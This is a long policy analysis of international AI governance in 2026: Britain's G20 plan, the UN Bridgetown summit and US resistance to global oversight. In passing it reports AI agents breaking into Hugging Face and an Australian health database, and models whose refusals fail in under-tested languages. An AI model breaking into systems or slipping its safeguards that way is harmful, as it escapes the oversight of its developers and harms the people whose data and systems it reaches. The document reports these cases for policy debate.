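AI was not a priority for Burnham in the summer, as he prepared to become prime minister, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. By September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* reported that he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a worldwide deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026). He also argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

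In early November, Burnham told *The Economist* that global standards for AI would be the theme of the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state media report on the interview, adds that Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and China. Burnham admitted that finding controls acceptable to both would not be easy.

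The plan became more urgent after a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 29 November. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, told Burnham there was no known way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's evidence that AI already does much of the work of building AI. For example, OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

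The next day, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had forced some services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers.

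The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four "guardrails" that he wants countries to agree:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
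- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Incident reporting and independent evaluation are also in the Paris declaration. Burnham is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, although none of his guardrails sets a limit on it. The Paris signatories do not mention it.

AISI's letter also suggests that the first guardrail is much harder to achieve than it sounds. If nobody knows how to ensure that a model does what its developers intend, an agreement between governments cannot ensure it either. Governments could agree that companies must not build or release certain systems until they have good evidence that they can control them. That would be a far stronger commitment, and Britain has not yet proposed it.

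### Standards first, with no new body

The British government's published plan does not include a new institution. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and to companies that want an independent evaluation of their models.

At first, Britain's AISI would do some of the work that others want from an international body. This would be faster because AISI already has staff and experience. The Budget provides another £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But AISI is part of the British government, and other countries that use its standards would want a say in them.

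Burnham's chosen precedent suggests that an AI body might follow the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, compares his plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. Brown brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, and their London summit in April 2009 established the Financial Stability Board. Burnham has not publicly asked for an equivalent for AI.

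Brown was also responding to a crisis that had already damaged most of the participating economies, while Burnham has to persuade governments to act mainly on what AI might do next. In early September 2026, however, all G20 members backed a US-led set of principles that favour existing regulators over new AI watchdogs and known harms over hypothetical ones (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). A compact without a new regulator could fit those principles, but rules to prevent runaway self-improvement would be harder to reconcile with them because that harm has not happened.

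Enikos describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and says Britain's first task will be to build consensus on technical standards. A coalition could go ahead without the United States or China, but it might then closely resemble the group that signed in Paris, and it would lose the main advantage of the G20, that both countries are members.

Burnham has also acknowledged that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments might therefore have to begin introducing safeguards earlier. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timeline could shift dramatically. So far, the only interim step with a deadline is AISI's publication of standards before Miami.

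### Why British legislation is to wait

When the Liaison Committee asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for such a bill. One argument for waiting is that frontier developers work in many countries, and common principles would help governments write compatible laws.

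In the meantime, the government intends to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would mainly protect possible targets, such as a hospital facing an AI-assisted attack, and does not set general safety rules for companies that develop AI models. Burnham accepted that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

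Many of the objections in Parliament are about this gap. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI law. It wanted duties that increase with the risk a system poses, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

Those regulators can act when a business's use of AI breaks rules on data protection, equality or consumer rights. They are less well placed to decide whether a company should train a model that might escape its control, because that danger can arise before anyone uses the model commercially.

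Calls for an AI law predate Burnham's government. In February, the human rights committee questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for its inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In June, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond opened a Lords debate on whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill by answering "Yes" (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)).

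Some of Burnham's colleagues also doubt his grasp of the subject. He admitted he had needed persuading to appoint a separate AI minister to the cabinet, and said he could hardly believe how much more important the issue had become in four months. According to Enikos, colleagues who know more about technology scorned the remark in WhatsApp chats.

Waiting for the G20 can only postpone the decision about legislation, because a G20 compact would not bind companies. Britain would still need its own law to make them follow whatever leaders agreed in Manchester. Britain also has more to regulate than most middle-sized countries, because Google DeepMind is based in London. A British law could cover the company's work there even though Google did not sign in Paris.

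If Parliament legislates first, it might fix tests in law that the G20 later replaces. Ministers could reduce that risk with a bill that creates the duties to test and report now and leaves the technical standards to later regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already lets the government add requirements in a similar way.

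## The UN Secretary-General's one-year deadline and the Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, a week before Burnham described the Manchester Compact to MPs, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. States could do this without founding a new organisation, although Guterres had favoured one in 2023. People at the summit also appealed for more computing power and expertise in poorer countries, whose governments say they cannot otherwise shape the rules or protect their citizens.

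### From an agency to a framework

In June 2023, Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He liked its mix of expert knowledge and limited regulatory power, but pointed out that only member states could create such a body. The next month he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. These bodies have very different powers, so his endorsement left open what the new entity could do.

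Guterres's requests became more modest after his advisory body reported in September 2024 without recommending an agency. He supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which it did recommend, and states created both. He also attended the WAICO signing in July 2026, but he maintains that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report republished by allAfrica.

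In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September 2026, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI development, a phrase Aguirre picked out in his statement that week. The next day, Guterres urged competitors in AI to cooperate, saying the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

In Barbados he explained more precisely what pacing would mean, saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". If Britain's AI Security Institute was right to tell Burnham six days later that nobody can yet control models reliably, developers are already breaking this condition and would have to slow down. But nothing the Secretary-General proposed for the framework limits the speed of development or lets anybody delay a model.

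### What the framework would contain

At the end of the summit, Guterres listed six elements:

- safety measures that countries share;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support to help every country put the rest into practice.

Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

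Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build national systems for AI safety. The name is similar to that of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in 2023 as a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing risks. An international version could work similarly, with each government deciding how much of it to write into law.

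Independent oversight is the element most likely to need an institution, because governments that distrust each other would all have to trust the overseer. As with verification in the September call, national institutes, private evaluators or a new body could do the work, and Guterres has not chosen among them.

Gill's national approach would be difficult for Barbados, which has no institute that could examine a frontier model. It would have to rely on another country's findings, and the institutes best able to produce them belong to a few rich states. Governments that want oversight they can trust may therefore ask for a shared team of evaluators. That team could grow into an organisation, but states could meet Guterres's request without creating one.

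In Barbados, Guterres said that the UN, the international financial system and the world trade system still reflected the world of 1945 and needed to adapt. He did not repeat his 2023 support for an AI agency in the remarks that UN News and Al Jazeera reported.

### Who would have to act by November 2027

A Secretary-General can propose a framework and invite governments to discuss it, but only states can adopt one. They would first need to choose a forum and someone to lead the talks. The General Assembly is the obvious forum, because it decides by majority vote and no country has a veto. It overrode American opposition once before, when it appointed the scientific panel's members.

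Guterres's statements differ on how much states must do by the deadline. In his speech he called on them to "develop within the next year" a framework that is "globally inclusive and principles-based", as quoted in Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a repost from Al Jazeera. He told reporters at the close that the summit was asking states to "begin discussions", which they could do without completing a framework within the year.

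The UN's recent record suggests a year is a short time for this. In September 2024, states agreed in principle to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They took eleven months to settle the terms of reference and almost six more to appoint the panel's members. Neither body has any power over states or companies, so a framework with common tests and independent oversight would raise harder questions. States could plausibly agree on a short list of principles by November 2027, but not have oversight working by then.

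Several meetings in 2027 could still help. Governments could discuss a draft at the Global Dialogue in May and attach the result to the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September. If the one-year deadline is counted from the day of the speech, it falls four days before the G20 summit in Manchester. Burnham and the UN could save work by using the same testing standards, or they could compete for the attention of the same officials.

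A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a text over the opposition of the United States and China, but it would not bind those countries' companies, which are the main AI developers. Al Jazeera wrote that international regulation "appears distant" while the two countries compete for the lead.

### The summit in Barbados

The UN and the government of Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The UN had expected about 150 people, in person and online. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, more than 250 delegates took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety organisations, universities and civil society.

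In his preview, Gill said the UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of testing institutes, members of the scientific panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. The organisers left military uses off the agenda, but Guterres raised them in a public conversation with Prime Minister Mia Mottley. He said the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and repeated his support for banning autonomous weapons.

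The summit also produced new signatory figures for the two earlier calls. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the September call, up from 26 states in late September. Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris declaration, which nine states had backed two weeks earlier.

Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they can enter a market. This goes well beyond the declaration, which companies are free to ignore. The requirement would put pressure on Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. But France could hardly impose it alone, because the EU makes most of the rules for selling AI systems in its single market.

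#### Mottley's case for small states

Mottley complained that small states "often do not have the opportunity" to influence the rules that affect them. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. In her view, safety and inclusion are inseparable because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

She was also specific about what she wanted from AI companies. When asked, she said that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said the kill switch had to be a condition of the sale.

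Mottley wants customers to control a shutdown switch, whereas the developers who signed in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms that they would control themselves. A customer's switch would protect a ministry or hospital whose AI supplier had become dangerous, and a government can ask for one in a contract without waiting for an international agreement. But using it would also cut off any hospital that relied on the model, so the government would need a backup. Nor would the switch help with the hacked bank, because an agent running on servers abroad can attack Barbados whether or not anyone there is a customer.

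The bank would find it harder to get compensation. A Barbadian court could order an American company to pay, but if the company had no assets on the island, the bank would need an American court to enforce the judgment. It would also have to prove which agent had attacked it, and the developer would probably hold most of the records. Small countries therefore have a direct interest in incident reporting and in cross-border liability rules, which the Paris signatories discussed but did not promise.

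Barbados is also a market of under 300,000 people, so a large developer could refuse its conditions and lose little. Caribbean governments would have more bargaining power if they bought AI services together on common terms. Mottley said that "the horse has already bolted", and that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

### What the Bridgetown call asks for

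The summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua names no governments that endorsed it. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the Bridgetown call is weaker evidence of state support than the lists of signatories to the September call or the WAICO agreement.

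Xinhua also reported three requests from the participants, who wanted:

- support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control;
- stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, particularly in the Global South;
- a basic level of computing power for every country, through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems.

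*Human control.* The initiative that the summit's participants backed is probably the September call by Norway and Finland, which Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). If so, the participants indirectly backed its request to explore an international institution. They did not propose a new institution of their own. The Finnish ministry summed up the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits countries share more evenly.

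The *stronger institutions* seem to be mostly national and regional ones, such as testing centres and the incident response teams that help to contain cyberattacks and repair the damage. Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 such teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. The World Bank classes about two dozen countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. A warning about a dangerous AI agent would be of little use to a government with nobody to act on it.

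A small state would struggle to keep a large GPU cluster busy, and the chips become outdated within a few years. Sharing one with neighbouring countries would spread the cost and leave fewer machines idle. European countries already do this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has bought supercomputers jointly and allocated time on them since it was founded in 2018. Its members can draw on the EU budget, but a Caribbean or African pool would depend much more on donors. Members of such a pool would also have to agree on who hosts the machines, who pays for electricity and repairs, and whose projects run first.

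The participants hoped that governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide the computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. His advisory body had recommended a fund in 2024, so poorer countries have reason to doubt that money will come quickly.

### Why poorer states link safety to computing power

Developers release their models worldwide, and an AI-assisted attack can cross any border, so a country is exposed to the risks of AI whether or not it has an AI industry. Rules on those risks will depend on test results. A government that cannot run tests or judge other people's cannot challenge the results in a negotiation, and has to trust the companies or the few states that have their own institutes.

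Guterres gave a figure that supports this complaint. He said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue, about two-thirds of the 163 that sent delegations, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant dedicated international talks, because the whole General Assembly had adopted resolutions on AI in 2024.

Local testing can also find dangers that a foreign evaluator would miss. According to allAfrica, the UN Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a creole that its developers had hardly tested. Speakers of that creole are well placed to discover the problem. This is the best argument for treating access and safety together, because the same testing centre would serve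 both.

The argument is weaker for computing power than for expertise. A country needs its own GPUs to run open-weight models and adapt them to its languages. But a closed model runs on the developer's computers, so a government mainly needs permission, skilled staff and enough time to test one. Regional pools would not provide that permission. A "basic level" of computing power would also not be enough to train a frontier model, so the pools would give members some independence as users but little influence over the leading developers.

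### Could joining the two aims slow agreement on safety?

An agreement that covers both safety and access gives governments more to disagree about. Talks on testing could stall because rich countries would not pay for GPU pools, or talks on the pools could stall over conditions on their use. In climate negotiations, rich countries promised in 2009 to provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year by 2020. They reached that sum two years late, by the OECD's count, and lost much trust in the meantime. A similar delay would matter more for AI, which is changing far faster than the climate.

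Some advocates of strict limits already give access a lower priority. In September, Aguirre welcomed calls for capacity-building but did not include it among the four measures he wanted every country to take immediately. He did not argue that capacity-building would delay those measures.

Money has also made agreement easier in the past. In 1987 states adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but China and India did not join. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The IAEA, which Guterres used as his model in 2023, offers a similar bargain, since it helps countries with nuclear medicine and power as well as inspecting them.

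The ozone treaty's founders, however, agreed the controls first and the fund three years later. Governments could likewise agree common AI tests and incident reports now and negotiate over computing power separately. Poorer states would have good reason to worry that the second agreement would never come, so they would probably want some funding at the start. Incident response teams and testing in local languages would be sensible first purchases, because they make everyone safer and cost much less than large GPU clusters.

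A UN framework will need something of this kind in any case, because developing countries hold a large majority in the General Assembly and have little reason to vote for duties they cannot afford to carry out. An agreement about the most dangerous models, by contrast, depends mainly on the few governments that have frontier developers. Those governments could agree on tests or limits without settling who pays for computing capacity in the Caribbean, and the main obstacles between them are unrelated to GPU pools.

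Smith, Microsoft's president, admitted in his message to the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also said that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI and cloud computing, so wider use is good for its business, which suggests why companies may prefer to talk about access. Poorer countries may also benefit, but donated or discounted computing power could make them more dependent on a supplier they are supposed to oversee.

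### The next Secretary-General's position

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, less than six weeks after setting his deadline. His successor will be in office for most of the one-year period and will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. In Barbados, Guterres said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", according to Grenada Chronicle.

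The UN has not yet chosen the next Secretary-General, so there is no official position from a successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and each of its five permanent members can block one. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council failed to agree on any of the eight candidates in its tenth secret straw poll on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 members in favour and four against, but two of those four have a veto. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, and only one of those five is a permanent member.

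The candidates' backgrounds give some indication of where they stand. Grynspan's agency, UN Trade and Development, recommended a shared global facility for AI computing power in its 2025 technology report, which is close to what the Bridgetown participants want. Nusseibeh's government signed the September call. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who trailed with seven in favour and eight against, runs the IAEA and knows better than most what inspections require. None of this commits a candidate to Guterres's deadline. Candidates who still need the approval of the United States, Russia and China also have a reason to avoid promising strong international controls on AI.

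The post could even be empty in January. Some diplomats think one of the UN's under-secretaries-general might then run the organisation as a caretaker. The Secretariat could still prepare papers on the framework, but a caretaker would find it harder to press heads of government for an agreement. American funding cuts have also already left the UN with less money for new work.

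## Why the United States rejects an international AI body, and what it has agreed with China

The United States government rejects any international body with authority over AI and prefers to deal with China directly. In September 2026 it announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China. After talks in Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so a new body without the United States would struggle to find out what they are training at home, though it could still influence what they sell abroad.

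### What American officials have said

American policy has barely changed in over a year. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He called existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation" and wanted American AI to become the global benchmark. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links this to a July executive order that aims for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models.

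Trump was more open to international checks on biological weapons. In his address to the General Assembly that week, he announced an effort to stop countries from researching them. The United States would pioneer an AI verification system for this effort, with a "constructive role" for the UN, according to WORLD's *Trump calls out UN and praises own peacemaking*. The system would use AI to check on weapons research, not on AI developers.

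In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, and Kratsios led the US delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. At the summit he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. In practice, Kratsios was urging countries to build their own AI on American technology.

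In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, opposed working with international governing bodies on any AI framework but saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with allies against certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Later that month, he launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit, offering partnerships among free-market economies in place of global governance (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

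Trump presented the policy to the General Assembly again on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He also announced that American documents would now call AI "superintelligence".

Kratsios repeated the rejection at the Security Council the next day. He said worries about losing control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through new global structures (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He added that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

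*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. The White House is isolated in dismissing the danger of AI, but less so in opposing an international authority, because Russia also told the Council that controls should be national.

### The reasons, and how supporters answer them

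#### Sovereignty

Kratsios told the Council that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Trump said US law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). In a social media post, he claimed tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, as quoted in Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). His administration therefore accepts government control of AI developers, but only by the US government.

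Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered in 2025 that regulation would stay with sovereign jurisdictions. This is true of the UN's panel and dialogue, which cannot regulate anyone. But it does little to answer objections to the stronger proposals, because an inspectorate or an international licence would limit what a government could decide alone.

Yoshua Bengio gave a different reply when he warned the Council in 2025 against ceding national sovereignty to AI companies or their models, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The intrusion into Australia's health database a year later supported his warning, because Australians have no vote on the American laws that govern how OpenAI must isolate its agents. Those laws are also limited. California requires large developers to report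 serious incidents, but Congress has not passed a general requirement to test frontier models before release.

The United States has also accepted foreign inspectors before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, international inspectors check private American chemical plants for weapons production. Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI agreement would weaken verification, because a government could invoke it for almost any frontier model. But the precedent shows that concerns about sovereignty alone have not kept the United States out of such arrangements when it wanted the result.

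There is also some tension in the American offer of "sovereignty", because a country that runs its public services on American chips, cloud computing and models depends on American suppliers and export policy. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the Council in 2025 about this kind of technological dependency, without singling out any supplier.

#### The cost to innovation

Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". In Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries", according to New India Abroad. Large companies can afford lawyers and lengthy tests that a start-up cannot, so strict rules may protect companies that are already ahead.

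Supporters of regulation point out that the leading companies are themselves asking for it. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the company heads were right to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them.

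This evidence is weaker than it looks, because incumbents trying to keep out competitors would also ask for regulation. But it shows that the companies with the most to lose from a slowdown consider the risk serious enough to accept one, at least if their competitors slow down too.

The burden on developers would depend heavily on what the body did. A duty to report serious incidents would add little work, but a licence that took a year to obtain could make a developer lose the lead. The September call limits its proposed institution to frontier models, and few start-ups can afford to train one, so Kratsios's argument about incumbents applies mainly to broader rules. His concern for developing countries is also hard to reconcile with what many of them have requested. The participants at the Bridgetown summit wanted safety measures and computing power together.

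Trump does not accept that there is a serious risk to weigh against these costs. He told the Assembly that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted mass deaths from global warming. Kovac notes that his claims about climate change were false. The comparison also does not address the evidence on AI, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

#### Distrust of the UN

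Trump complained that "globalist bureaucrats whom nobody ever elected" impose their agenda through the UN. His main example was the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, which he accused of secretly establishing a global carbon tax. In the same passage, reproduced in *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (Griffing, 2026), he also took credit for cutting the UN budget by 15% in 2026 and eliminating more than 4,000 posts.

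The shipping example does not support the complaint very well. Governments, not officials, vote on the agency's rules, and the press reported their April 2025 vote to approve a draft of the carbon price. In October they postponed the final decision by a year after the United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. The real concern is probably that a carbon price could still have bound the American shipping industry against its government's wishes.

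Kratsios's more serious worry is centralised power. In Delhi he said that measures taken in the name of safety "increase the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical control". He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. An authority that could stop any company from training a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but a body that only collected incident reports and published tests would not give anyone that kind of control. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that advanced AI could itself concentrate power in a few companies, countries or individuals, and he wanted governments to have more visibility into its development.

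Supporters could also put the institution outside the UN, perhaps in the G7, which Støre has mentioned. But Kratsios objected to "new global governance" structures in general, so this would probably not overcome US opposition.

#### Competition with China

Trump told the Assembly, "We're leading now over China by a lot," and said that whoever masters AI first will win. If that is true, a rule that slows American companies could deprive the country of a lasting advantage, particularly if China agreed to the same rule and ignored it.

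South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had told the Council a year earlier that countries could compete for national interest and still cooperate for everyone's benefit. His statement is too general to resolve the difficult cases, where the two conflict. Bengio addressed cheating more directly, saying that agreements need to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers are working on software and hardware that would make verification possible.

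The fear that China would cheat is a good argument against a promise that nobody checks, but it is also a reason to want a body that can check. Such checks are still immature and could expose valuable secrets, and the United States has more to lose from that because its companies are ahead. But a country that leads "by a lot" risks less by spending a few months on testing than one that is barely in front.

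It is also unclear what China would accept. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. But China's ambassador did not propose inspections of frontier models to the Council in September, and WAICO has no power to carry them out. The United States could test China's position by offering mutual inspections, but has not publicly done so.

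### What the United States has agreed with China

In July 2026, a Brookings briefing described a widening divide between the United States and China at the summer's AI summits. Two months later, before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. After the summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and an incident channel, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

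Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the results differently. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports Trump's remark about guardrails and China's account. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports Bessent's comments on military decisions.

| Month in 2026 | Subject | Basis for it |
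|---|---|---|
| September | Dialogue on AI | American announcement after the summit |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | American announcement; Bessent had mentioned the idea beforehand |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's description of the talks, without details |
| November | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's description; in no written statement released after the talks |

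Bessent's point about military decisions would be the most significant if it were in writing. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. A rule for all military decisions made with AI would cover far more, including the choice of targets. But "involved" could mean choosing each target or approving a long list in seconds, and without an agreed text, neither government has to accept the other's interpretation.

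American and Chinese officials held an earlier round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office.

The incident channel is the most practical of the arrangements, and rival powers have made similar ones work. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That agreement needed no new organisation. For AI, the United States and China would still have to agree on what counts as an incident and make sure that companies reported incidents to them in time.

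A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An attack by an AI agent could cause similar suspicion, because the victim might not know at first whether a government had ordered it.

A bilateral channel gives other countries no direct benefit. If an American AI agent broke into another Australian database, the United States would have no duty under this arrangement to tell Australia or other countries such as Kenya and Barbados. The channel could reduce the risk that an accident starts a conflict between the two main AI powers, but it would not replace the shared incident reporting requested in the September call and the Paris declaration.

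Stanciuc reported that the United States did not sign the Paris declaration either, although Bessent took part in the talks. The declaration creates no institution and sets no penalties, so objections to a powerful UN agency cannot fully explain the American position. The United States seems more comfortable with narrow arrangements between governments, which it can negotiate itself and leave easily.

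### What a body could do without the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI are based in the United States, so an international body could not inspect them there without American consent. These companies may run their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never sell some of them.

Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the AI Safety Connect event at the UN in September 2025, told Axios (2025) that he wanted a faster move towards a global regime "with full U.S. support", but no American official spoke at the event.

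#### The case for starting anyway

A group of countries could set common standards and require companies to meet them before selling in their markets, much as Aguirre and Emmanuel Macron have suggested.

The EU already has part of the necessary law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, have independent experts evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An international body could write the tests, and the EU and other members could enforce them through their own laws.

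Regulators can sometimes also use market access to secure inspections abroad. The American medicines regulator inspects factories in India and China that make drugs for sale in the United States. It has no authority over those countries, but a manufacturer that refuses an inspection can lose its American customers. AI regulators could similarly require a developer to admit evaluators before release and to report incidents during internal testing.

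Evaluators can test open-weight models without permission, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An international body could therefore examine these models in detail even if neither the United States nor China were a member, but only after their release.

American companies also train and run models outside the United States. Britain could inspect Google DeepMind's London laboratory under its own law, and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, could do the same at the large data centre that OpenAI and its partners announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The companies might respond by moving sensitive work to the United States, but data centres are expensive and slow to replace.

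#### The case that it could verify little

Control over sales does not cover internal testing or models that a company uses only to design their successors. The AI Act was not written for this problem, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

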